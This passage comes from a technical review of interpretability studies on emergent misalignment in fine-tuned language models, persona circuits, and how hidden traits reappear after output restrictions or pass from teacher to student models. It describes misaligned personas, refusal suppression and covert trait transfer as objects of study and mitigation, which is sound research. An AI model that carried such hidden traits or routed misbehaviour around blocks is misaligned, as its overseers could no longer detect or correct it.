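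One possible reason is that $b$ contains a little of the misalignment direction and a lot that is irrelevant. In a model with one adapter at layer 24 of 48, deleting the misalignment direction from $b$ reduced misalignment by 30%. Deleting it from the whole residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and deleting it at every layer reduced misalignment by 98%. The adapter therefore needs the direction for nearly all of its effect but supplies only part of the activation along it. The rest probably comes from other components, including later ones that respond to $b$ by writing more of the direction.

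The two vectors may also produce similar downstream effects by different routes. When the researchers steered the original model with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42, far more than random vectors produced. This is some of the little evidence about what happens after a misaligned model has written its direction. It resembles the refusal result of Cheng and colleagues, whose dissimilar vectors fed nearly the same circuit, but it is weaker. A cosine of 0.42 means that only about 18% of the squared length of one change lies along the other. The changes could also be similar simply because both vectors make the model write similar words. The experiment also compares two causes of general misalignment, not two of its behaviours.

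### Narrow and general adapters

The smaller medical fine-tune had nine rank-1 adapters at different layers. To work out what each one does, the researchers collected aligned and misaligned answers on medical and non-medical topics, then trained simple classifiers to tell these groups apart by how strongly each adapter activated. The best classifier, for aligned against misaligned medical answers, was only 69% accurate. The weights the classifiers gave each adapter were more informative, especially on the tokens where fine-tuning had most changed the model's predictions. Only two adapters separated medical misalignment from other misalignment, while six others separated misaligned from aligned answers outside medicine. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division.

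A single fine-tune can therefore contain one part that contributes to the behaviour it was trained on and another that contributes to broad misbehaviour. Bad medical advice, for example, has its own source in addition to the general one. This isn't evidence of separate circuits for tone, advice and goals, because the six general adapters affect all three together.

The researchers also extracted directions from misaligned answers on particular topics. Using the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. The topic directions had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, so each may be a mixture of general misalignment and a topic. If so, later layers would combine the two, much as the preschool persona combined a child's voice with the difficulty of a question.

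### Why the general solution wins

A model trained only on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions and about 60% of medical ones. The model still became broadly misaligned when five-sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects. With enough good advice to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Soligo and colleagues found a way to train the narrow behaviour by adding a second term to the training objective:

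$$L = L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first term rewards predicting the bad medical answers. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on other subjects have moved from those of the original chat model, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this penalty. With a strong penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker one, some models seemed narrowly misaligned but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned weights, so they had already learned the general solution at low strength.

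The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one with a smaller change to the weights, and random noise in the weights damaged it less. Further training without the penalty made narrow models broadly misaligned. According to the 2026 paper, the general direction also has more influence on the model's predictions of pre-training text.

It is odd that a policy of general malice should predict medical answers better than a policy of medical malice. One hypothesis is that the narrow policy depends on recognising medical questions, and that mistakes are expensive. Training penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the correct next word. Suppose a general policy gives the bad answer's key word a probability of 0.5 on all ten questions, for an average loss of 0.69. A narrow policy gives it 0.6 on nine questions but fails to recognise the tenth as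 medical and gives it 0.01. Its average loss is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.51 + 4.61}{10} \approx 0.92$$

The narrow policy is better on nine out of ten questions but worse overall. Models usually recognise medical questions well, though, so it is unclear how often such mistakes happen in practice.

These results help explain why different fine-tunes converge, since each one finds the same efficient solution. They also show that a model can give bad medical advice without the rest of the misaligned behaviour. The general solution moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. Later layers may respond unusually strongly to the general direction, perhaps because many components read it or because a few read it strongly.

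### Three attention heads in common

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that write misalignment directions. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each, on the medical, financial and sports data. For each copy they calculated a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They worked at layer 23 (counting from zero), where fine-tuning moved the residual stream towards the direction on every validation prompt in all three copies.

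To rank the heads, they ran the original model and replaced one head's output on the prompt with the output of the same head in a fine-tuned copy. They then measured how much closer the residual stream at the last prompt token came to the misalignment direction $\hat{v}$:

$$R(H) = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, \hat{v}) - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, \hat{v})$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream after layer 23, and $R(H)$ is averaged over the 50 prompts. The 368 candidate heads were all in the 23 layers before that point.

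Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three copies. If the top fives were chosen at random, about 0.001 heads would appear in all three on average. Random choice is too easy a baseline, though, because heads just before layer 23 may have a natural advantage and some heads may change under any fine-tuning. Beyond the top five, the rankings were only moderately correlated (0.46 to 0.60), and each pair of copies shared seven of its top ten heads.

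Transplanting a copy's top five heads together into the original model reproduced about a fifth of the shift towards misalignment in the medical copy and about half in the other two. The rest must come from other heads or from MLPs, which Haseeb and Tahir did not rank.

They then tested behaviour by letting each fine-tuned copy write freely while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with what those heads would have produced in the original model. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model rated both misaligned and coherent, across nine prompts with 16 answers each.

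| Condition | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads restored to the original | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads from the same layers restored | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The random figures are averages over ten sets, and the top five heads did better than every set. The gap was smallest in the medical copy, at 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2). The answers did not become less coherent. In a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice, restoring the medical copy's five heads hardly changed the model's preference between aligned and misaligned answers, which suggests the effect isn't a general result of medical fine-tuning.

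### Swapping heads between models

To find out whether the shared heads do the same thing in each model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the three heads' outputs in one copy with those from another. They measured $S$, the model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over a fixed aligned one, based on the average log-probability per token. The recovery ratio is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{S_{\text{donor heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}{S_{\text{own heads}} - S_{\text{original heads}}}$$

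A ratio of 1 means another copy's heads have the same effect as the model's own, and 0 means they have no more effect than the original model's. In the financial copy, for example, $S$ averaged 0.013 with its own heads, −0.107 with the original model's and −0.037 with the medical copy's, so the medical heads recovered a little under 60% of the effect.

That was the weakest of the six transplants, with an average ratio of 0.59 across prompts. The strongest, from sports to medical, had a ratio of 1.19. On every prompt with a measurable effect, the borrowed heads moved the preference in the same direction as the model's own, including one prompt where the fine-tuned heads made the misaligned answer less likely. The heads in all three copies therefore seem to respond similarly to any given prompt, rather than adding the same push on every prompt.

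These results come from nine prompts and one small model. The three fine-tunes also used the same optimiser seed, so Haseeb and Tahir cannot rule out that the heads would differ between independent training runs. The fixed answers came from the medical copy, which may favour its own style. A transplanted head's output also reflects differences in the donor's earlier layers, so the important change may have happened before the head.

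The larger limit for a persona feature is how Haseeb and Tahir selected the heads. A head ranked highly only if it moved the residual stream towards the misalignment direction at layer 23, so the shared heads are ones that write the direction. In the earlier worked example, these heads set $z$, the strength of the feature. The overlap is good evidence that the models share a way of activating the persona, at least for these three kinds of advice, but it is little evidence about which components read the direction. Their ranking left out all heads in the last 13 layers, where most of the reading presumably happens. Their judge also gave each answer only one misalignment score, so the results don't separate tone, advice and goals.

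### Code, format and the limits of convergence

The convergence is much weaker outside the advice data. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from models fine-tuned on data in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 across layers, but the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. Format seems to matter as well as content. In Qwen2.5-32B, rewriting the bad medical advice as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original medical direction, while training on ordinary chat about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, produced one with a similarity of 0.80. These directions may therefore represent conversational advice or opinion as well as a malicious character.

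Deleting a direction found in one misaligned model can increase misalignment in another. In the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, deleting its own direction reduced misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while deleting the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. Deleting the insecure-code direction should have made little difference if it played no part in the medical model, so it may help to restrain misbehaviour there.

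Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts that the original model represented as close to the training data (the average rank correlation with distance was −0.73). Models with an evil system prompt showed no consistent pattern. However, this evidence concerns when the persona becomes active. The same later layers could use the persona feature in both cases, even if fine-tuning strengthened it mainly on familiar prompts and a system prompt strengthened it everywhere.

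The training method also affects whether a model uses the persona at all. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. LoRA gave 3.4% broadly misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, gave 0.3%. LoRA also moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away. As the LoRA rank increased from 1 to 64, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses the persona, which already makes such code more likely, whereas full fine-tuning can build the dedicated mechanism. Consistent with this, pushing the original model towards the persona reduced its loss on insecure code, but the same push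 made almost no difference after full fine-tuning.

Two models can therefore both learn to write insecure code, one through the persona and one without it. But capacity isn't the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers. The effect of rank also didn't appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, and full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

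Drake and Eberstadt also question how similar the directions are within the advice data. Activations vary much more along some directions of the residual stream than along others, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. After whitening, which corrects for this, the cosine similarity between their financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The code and medical directions were the most similar, at 0.27, while independent LoRA runs on the same code data gave 0.75 to 0.84. In a behavioural test, deleting a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but deleting the code direction didn't reduce it. They did not report the same test between the financial and sports models, where the drop in similarity was largest. The earlier transfer from medical advice to sports shows that the advice directions can substitute for each other.

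In one of their experiments, they took the code-trained direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the second model had never been trained on the harmful code, so the components that turned the direction into misaligned answers were already there. Fine-tunes with quite different directions could still rely on these same components, and comparing cosine similarities or shared heads would not detect it.

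## Do different personas run through different circuits?

The misaligned fine-tunes were all variations on one malicious character. Researchers have also compared the parts a single model uses to play a joker, a teacher or a small child. Two of these comparisons seem to contradict each other. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) traced six personas to the same three attention heads, while *Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan) found that eight personas shared only about a fifth of their features.

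### Three heads for six personas

Izawa and colleagues studied six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (a chronically helpless character). To see where the persona direction forms, they extracted the usual difference-of-means persona vectors from the residual stream and from the output of every attention and MLP block. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed gradually through the early layers, changed sharply at one attention block (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed nearly the same through the final layer.

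The researchers added each block's own vector back to its output. The trait became much stronger only when they did this at that attention block, or one layer earlier for hallucination in Qwen. This comparison favours blocks that write a large difference, because a block that contributes little to the persona also has only a small vector added to it.

They then ranked the heads within the layer. If $v_i$ is the average difference that head $i$ writes to the residual stream between persona and neutral replies, its score is

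$$s_i = v_i \cdot \sum_j v_j$$

where the sum runs over all heads in the layer. The scores add up to the squared length of the layer's persona vector, so each score measures how much of that vector comes from one head. Three heads in each model had high scores for every persona, and Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. Steering any one of them strengthened the traits, although the most effective head varied between personas.

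The heads also matter when a system prompt sets the persona instead of a steering vector. In Qwen, zeroing the high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, one after another, made the trait score fall sharply. Zeroing random heads or high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 didn't. Coherence and general knowledge stayed stable. Because the removals were cumulative, the fall is evidence about heads in three layers, not just the three in layer 20.

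Steering only the style modulation heads changed the persona with less damage to the text. In Qwen, the average humour score attainable while replies stayed coherent was 60.7 out of 100, against 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP. The heads were the best of five places to steer in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were all attempts to strengthen evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful replies involve more than style and come from more complex circuits, so the three heads may explain less of a malicious persona than of a humorous one. The pattern is also less simple in two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, which have such heads in several layers.

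Even when six personas use the same heads, they need not share a computation. If one head writes the vector $(3, 0)$ when the persona is evil and $(0, 3)$ when it is humorous, and the other heads write nothing, that head's score is 9 in both cases. But the two vectors are perpendicular, and later layers could process them with different components. Izawa and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out, because they steered each head with a different vector for each persona.

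### Eight personas with few features in common

Murugan compared personas in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs. The overlap between two personas, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged 21.3% and ranged from 15.9% to 27.1%. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 "signature" features, mostly in layers 21 to 24 of the model's 26. Murugan interprets this as specialisation, with personas acting as high-level programs that run on top of more basic language processing.

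Differences in circuit size could explain some of the low overlap. The number of signature features varies by a factor of two, so the circuits probably differ in size too, which limits their Jaccard index. A set of 620 features that lies entirely inside a set of 1,369 has an index of only 45%. Earlier comparisons of circuits also found that features vary between prompts for the same behaviour, so the natural baseline is the overlap between two conversations with the same persona.

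A more basic problem is that personas use different words. If one persona answers a question about the weather with "Aye" and another with "Certainly", the features that promote those words will differ even if the model produces both replies in the same way. The signature features concentrate in the last few layers, where a model selects particular words. Murugan's steering test doesn't resolve this. Amplifying a persona's features at strengths of 1.0 to 1.5 reliably changed the output, but features that only raised the scores of characteristic words would also do that.

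One control would be to have two personas give the same one-word answer, such as "no", and trace an attribution graph from that word for each persona. Any difference between the graphs could not then come from the choice of word.

### How much of the difference is content?

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 4B four characters to play: a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Users sent emotional messages to each character and to the ordinary Assistant. The researchers looked mainly at the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, which avoided part of the vocabulary problem because the persona had not yet written anything. They also looked at the words "you" in the message and "I" in the reply.

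They discarded features that were rarely active or about equally active everywhere, and many that depended on the exact wording of the prompt. They then counted a feature as present in a character if its average strength for that character was at least half its highest average among the five characters.

| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
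| Present in all four personas | 34 | 30 | 12 |
| Present in all four and the Assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 |
| Features for tone | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Features for a concept or subject | 2 | 24 | 42 |

The personas therefore separate with depth, which is consistent with Murugan's late signature features, but they don't separate completely. At layer 22, each persona had between 26% and 35% of the features. If features were distributed independently among personas, only one to three would be present in all four, but 12 were. The true overlap is probably larger, because the filtering removed features that every persona uses equally.

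The characters differ mostly in tone and subject matter. By layer 17, Jamy had features for hard work and grittiness, while Poppy had features for young children and a childlike manner. These features also work outside their own character. When Danilov and colleagues used them to steer the ordinary Assistant, between 94% and 100% of the tone features had a consistent effect, depending on the layer. For concept features, the share fell from 100% at layer 9 to 71% at layer 22.

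If a childlike tone feature can make the Assistant childlike, the components that read it aren't specific to Poppy. The personas would then differ in which features they activate but largely share the later layers that turn those features into text. Some of Murugan's 21.3% may likewise reflect differences in what the characters talk about and how they sound. The evidence is limited because Danilov and colleagues steered at twice each feature's peak strength and graded the effects with a language model. A feature could also change the tone of two characters through different components in each.

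### Personas in the weights

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the model's weights. They ran a few hundred to a few thousand examples of a persona's dialogue through a model and scored each weight by

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot A_j$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight and $A_j$ is the average size of the input it receives. They kept the highest-scoring weights in each row and set the rest to zero. The pruned network should then behave in character without a persona prompt. In Llama 2 13B, accuracy on a power-seeking test rose from 41.0% with a prompt to about 52% with pruning, and fine-tuning reached 64.0%.

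The personas are almost identical on this measure. For opposite Myers–Briggs types, such as introverts and extraverts, the two sets of kept weights differed by only 0.75% to 1.34%, with slightly larger differences in MLPs than in attention. If each set contains 40% of the weights and the two differ at 1.34% of all positions, their Jaccard index is about 97%. This is weak evidence for a shared persona circuit, because the size of a weight is the same for every persona and most of the surviving weights probably serve language in general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that removing up to 60% of the connections in each layer may also harm fluency, factual recall or reasoning in ways that coarse tests miss.

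Ye and colleagues also tested a contrastive version, which assigns each contested weight to whichever of two opposed personas has the higher score. It raised power-seeking accuracy further, to as much as 56.5%. Because this method forces the two sets of weights to be separate, their separation isn't evidence that the unpruned model keeps the personas apart. Without the contrastive step, pruning often failed to distinguish closely related personality types. For example, the networks for INFJ and INFP, which differ in one letter, had activations with a cosine similarity of 0.97 at layer 25 and 0.99 at layer 39, and switching between them failed.

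Personas share all of their most important heads, about 97% of their weights, or a fifth of their features, depending on which unit is compared. This choice alone could produce most of the apparent disagreement between Izawa and colleagues and Murugan, as it did when Li and Subramani compared unrelated tasks.

### From cue to character to words

The two findings also concern different stages of processing. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, by Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026), describes role-play in three steps: the model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable intention, and turns that intention into words. The heads that Izawa and colleagues found would belong to the first or second step, and the late features that Murugan found would belong to the third.

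Other experiments support parts of this sequence. Poonia and Jain, who found that early MLPs enrich the words describing a persona, also identified a few heads that attend disproportionately to racial and colour-based identities. So heads that gather clues, unlike the style modulation heads, can be specific to one kind of character. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues found that the activations of different personas diverge strongly only in the final third of the layers. In Ye and colleagues' figures, by contrast, the INFJ and INFP networks became slightly more alike in the last layers. But they compared whole activations of pruned networks, where general features of the text may hide a small difference in character.

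*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the middle step directly in Llama 3.1 8B. Attention heads store a key and a value for every earlier token, and each new token reads from this store, called the K/V cache. The researchers had the model play a terse nurse talking to a user who had killed a sourdough starter. As the model wrote, they replaced part of its cache with values from a run in which it played Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate.

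| Layers replaced | Priya's typical phrases per 100 words | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | not reduced to repetition |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 |

Only the middle layers transferred the character while keeping the text varied, as measured by the number of different words divided by the total. Replacing the values in every layer produced more of Priya's phrases but also loops such as "three months, three months". Izawa and colleagues found the style modulation heads in layer 14 of the same model, which is inside the middle band, but the band covers 12 of the 32 layers, so the overlap could be a coincidence. The replaced values in the early band were as close to Priya's as those in the middle band, so an internal resemblance to a persona doesn't guarantee that the model will express it.

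This experiment used one pair of characters and ten replies of at most 50 tokens per condition. The phrases counted as Priya's included her name, "bootcamp" and "um", so the results mostly measure vocabulary. The transplanted cache also contained traces of what Priya had already said. When both runs read identical tokens in a control, the late activations still moved towards Priya with the same pattern across layers, but that control measured the internal state, not the text.

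Together, these studies suggest that clues about a character pass through a fairly narrow set of middle components and then spread into many late features. No one has shown both stages in a single model. The evidence for the narrow stage comes from Qwen and Llama, while that for the late features comes from two small Gemma models. The larger Gemma model that Izawa and colleagues tested had style heads in several layers, so the middle stage may be less narrow in that family.

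### When the assistant returns

In long conversations, models often slide from a character back into a generic helpful assistant. According to *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, this often happens when the requested personality is still present but too weak to overcome the default. A small adjustment that strengthened the character's signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning.

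All four of Danilov and colleagues' personas kept some of the Assistant's features, which may explain why the default is so readily available. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character, though emotional messages may prompt that response from anyone. A feature for being an AI or language model was active in 47% to 99% of samples, even when the character was a dog.

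The personas added a state that Danilov and colleagues call immersive simulation mode. One of its main features was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's samples, 45% of Jane's and nearly all of those for the other three personas. When the researchers suppressed it, the model started to sound like the Assistant trying to play a character. Because it plays a role in several quite different personas, and in stories, it is the best candidate for a process common to role-play in general.

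Anthropic found something similar with the Assistant Axis. Pushing a model towards the Assistant end made it more resistant to role-play prompts, and pushing it away made it more willing to take on other identities. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) separates two things that usually go together, representing a character in the conversation and speaking as that character in the first person. When the persona no longer has its privileged place in the system prompt, an agent can stop speaking as the persona while still representing it. A list of active features could therefore look much the same whether or not the persona controls the reply.

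### Several behaviours of one persona

Different personas, such as evil and humour, can share components even if one persona's behaviours, such as evil advice and evil goals, do not. The reverse is also possible. A model might use one circuit for tone and another for goals, whatever the character. Different personas would then overlap heavily, although each persona's tone and goals would come from separate circuits. Alternatively, each persona might have its own process that feeds into all of its behaviours. Personas would then overlap little, while the behaviours of each one would share almost all their components.

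Izawa and colleagues, Murugan, Ye and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues all compared one character with another. Izawa and colleagues' score for evil, for example, is a single number that could combine a cold tone with harmful advice. Their three attention heads write the persona direction, so they lie mostly upstream of it, like the heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in misaligned fine-tunes. Removing the three heads therefore can't show whether later layers handle the persona's behaviours together.

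The most relevant evidence comes from Danilov and colleagues, who partly separated the Assistant's behaviours by steering with individual features. At layer 9, a single feature could bring back the whole character, so that the Assistant replaced the persona and commented on how it would play the part. At layer 17, different features made a persona comfort the user, ask whether there were any questions, or offer to be available, without changing its identity. By layer 22 the remaining features were narrower still, and one represented Gemma as a language model from Google. This resembles the branching network, with a broad early representation and separate later ones for individual traits. But Danilov and colleagues did not measure whether the layer 9 features feed the layer 17 ones, and the comforting and question-asking features could still feed into a shared later process.

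A persona can also act on a behaviour that has a separate origin. *Refusal Lives Downstream* (2026) examines how a persona direction suppresses refusal. Adding the refusal direction back at late layers partly restored refusals, but adding it back at early layers did not. Removing the persona direction from a window of late layers restored refusals to their normal level, while removing a random direction did not. The paper concludes that the model still computes the refusal earlier and that the persona only blocks its expression.

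In this case the persona gated a process that was already running rather than supplying the computation behind the behaviour. If a malicious persona gated refusals in this way and also changed the model's stated goals, the two effects might share only the persona direction. But the experiment covers only refusal, and a single late gate could control several behaviours. Removing the persona direction from the same layers and measuring tone and stated goals would test whether those behaviours pass through that gate too.

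## What happens when one of a trait's outlets is blocked?

A persona direction can stop a model from refusing while earlier layers still compute the refusal, so losing a behaviour doesn't mean the process behind it has gone. The same problem arises when developers block one of the ways a trait shows itself. If one internal state drives many behaviours, blocking one should leave the state intact, and the trait should still show in the others. But if the trait only makes certain words more likely, forbidding those words should end it.

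Forbidding words at the output changes nothing inside the model at that point in the text. It sets some probabilities to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p_A(v \mid x) = \frac{p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $A$ is the set of allowed words and $v$ is one of them. Suppose an ordinary model gives "raven" a probability of 0.02, "crow" 0.08 and "table" 0.90. Two other models have a preference for ravens. In one, the preference is represented as a concept, which also raises the probability of related words, while in the other it raises only the probability of the word "raven".

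| Model | "raven" | "crow" | "table" | "crow" once "raven" is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Concept | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Push on one word | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

After the restriction, the concept is still visible but the push is gone. As with steering, researchers would also have to trace the components in between to learn whether the concept reaches "raven" and "crow" through one computation or two.

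### A preference that reappears

Developers often train a "student" model on text from a "teacher" model, and earlier work found that a student can pick up its teacher's preference even if the text never mentions it. An obvious defence is to forbid the tokens that carry the preference. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this defence on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B with 16 traits, of which eight were a love of some rare animal and eight were emotions. A system prompt gave the teacher its trait, and a user asked it to continue a list in one of six formats that contain no words, such as three-digit numbers or DNA-like strings.

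They looked for traces of the trait, meaning characters that the teacher wrote at some position more often than a neutral model did, by more than the usual difference between neutral prompts. They then forbade the strongest trace, generated new lists and looked again. Of the 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 had a trace at the start, and in 102 a new one appeared after the first restriction. None appeared in 24 runs that compared neutral prompts with each other.

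The figure of 102 overstates how much of this is specific to particular traits. Most of the early traces were common to all the traits, and a prompt about loving, hating or merely thinking about something had much the same effect. Kim and Choi therefore put all eight animal teachers under identical restrictions and took two samples from each. The trait could still be identified from the restricted outputs, since in 45 of 48 cases a teacher's first sample resembled its own second sample more than any other teacher's, compared with six expected by chance.

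The inner state hardly changed. To isolate it, the researchers ran the same text under the trait prompt, a neutral prompt and another trait's prompt, and compared the final residual streams. In Qwen, the resulting trait vector's lowest cosine similarity with its starting direction had a median of 0.977, compared with 0.989 for two unrestricted samples. Some of this stability is expected, because the prompt stayed the same and a restriction affects the state only through the text the model then writes. The vector also comes from the end of the network, where every outlet reads the same stream, so its stability is weak evidence about the earlier steps.

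### One relay and several writers

Kim and Choi traced those steps further by replacing the outputs of chosen components with the values they have in the neutral teacher on the same text. Eight "storage" heads in the middle layers write the trait into the tokens of the user's question. Replacing the outputs of these heads left only 43% of the push towards the trait's name in Qwen and 49% in Llama, while replacing those of random heads left 96 to 100%. Sixteen "relay" heads, 1.4% of Qwen's total, then read the stored information at the commas and spaces of the answer.

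The relay affects two different behaviours. Teachers that loved large animals tended to write larger numbers, and patching the relay changed the correlation between an animal's weight and the size of the numbers from 0.62 to −0.22. When a restriction prevented the model from writing any numbers, teachers often wrote the trait's name openly. The same patch cut the rate of these open statements from 9.2% to 1.3% for the raven teacher and from 48% to 2.9% for a teacher that loved the colour orange, but only from 94.6% to 74.8% for one that loved ice. The hidden bias and the open statements therefore pass largely through the same heads, which is the result expected for a shared component in the earlier knockout table.

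Blocking the attention heads that the researchers had identified using numbers also stopped new traces in the DNA-like and hexadecimal formats. The last one or two layers were more specialised. Neurons that write numbers explained 54% of the trait's effect on hexadecimal strings, 23% on code and only 6% on DNA-like strings. So the trait passes through a shared middle stage and then through different components that write the output, as in the branching network.

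The relay may not be specific to traits, however. Between 77% and 95% of the reproducible change in the outputs was common to all traits, and the relay carried about half of that common change. It could be a route for any instruction in a system prompt.

Eight late "identity" heads form another route alongside the relay, reading the trait word directly from the system prompt. On fixed text, patching these heads reduced the difference between two traits of the same kind to 51–66% of its original size, while patching the relay left 95–96% and patching the storage heads left 91–102%. Kim and Choi call this a double dissociation, a pattern in which damaging one part impairs one function and spares another, while damaging a second part does the reverse.

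Their other results make the separation look less clean. Patching the relay heads while the raven and snail teachers were writing cut the difference between their outputs to 39%, and patching the identity heads cut it to 31%. Both patches also sharply reduced open mentions of the raven. Four heads belong to both groups, and a supplementary test with a different selection of heads found no clean double dissociation. The trait seems to have two routes to the output, but they overlap.

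### A concept or a push on one word

An experiment with 28 animals of very different sizes gives further evidence that the prompted trait is a concept. Kim and Choi found directions for size and speed using prompts that mentioned no animal, then held the model's activations along those directions at their neutral values while it wrote. The spread between the animals' numbers fell from 2.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Holding two random directions fixed did not change the spread.

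The result was different for teachers fine-tuned on short answers such as "My favorite animal is the raven", mixed with ordinary replies. While these models wrote numbers, the token that gained most was the first piece of the animal's name. For the teacher trained to favor the chub, a fish, the word "fish" ranked only 2,588th. Forbidding the name moved the excess to other words that began with the same piece, and forbidding that piece left no measurable trace of the trait. Between 91% and 99% of the push came from a part of the late neurons' activity that was the same at every position, so it acted as a nearly constant bonus for one token, similar to the direct output push.

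Much of the contrast comes from the training data. Answers about different animals differ only in the animal's name, so training rewards a higher score for the name and little else. Emergent misalignment probably doesn't work this way, because no single word recurs in every answer that gives bad medical or financial advice, and the resulting misbehaviour appears in conversations with quite different vocabulary.

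### What a student model learns

To test whether the traced heads also matter for transfer, Kim and Choi trained students on ordinary number lists from a raven teacher and a snail teacher, then measured how much more the raven teacher's student favoured ravens than the snail teacher's student did. Patching the relay while the teachers wrote the lists reduced this difference by 46% (95% confidence interval 20 to 72%), compared with patching random heads. Patching the relay and identity heads together reduced it by 52% (18 to 87%).

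Restricting the output sometimes worked better. A restriction on 14 traces cut the difference to 26% of its original size, although the two teachers' character frequencies still differed 81% as much as before. The visible traces are therefore a poor guide to what a student learns, and their reappearance after a restriction doesn't mean the restriction was useless. All of these student results come from one pair of animals, one format and one model.

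### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Restricting a model's output leaves its weights unchanged. If developers instead block a trait inside the model during fine-tuning, the weights can change in ways that bring the trait back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) observed this in *BLOCK-EM* when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give incorrect financial advice.

They used a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of 32 and screened its features by steering, much as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-4o. The candidates were the 250 features that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened most and the 250 it had weakened most. They kept 20 that could both make the original model misaligned and repair the misaligned one.

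The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{advice}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; s_k (z_k - z_k^{\text{original}})\big)^2$$

Here $z_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{original}}$ is its strength in the original model on the same text. The sign $s_k$ is $+1$ for a feature that harmful training strengthens and $-1$ for one that it weakens, so the penalty applies only to changes in the harmful direction. The formula applies at each token of the training answers, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

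Without the penalty, 40% of answers to separate test prompts were misaligned. The rate was 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, although 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. When the researchers also froze all the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 features also worked for fine-tuning in other fields, and at one intermediate strength it cut misalignment by an average of 93% across six fields. Penalising 20 random features had no such effect, and penalising the 20 features that had changed most reduced misalignment only partly.

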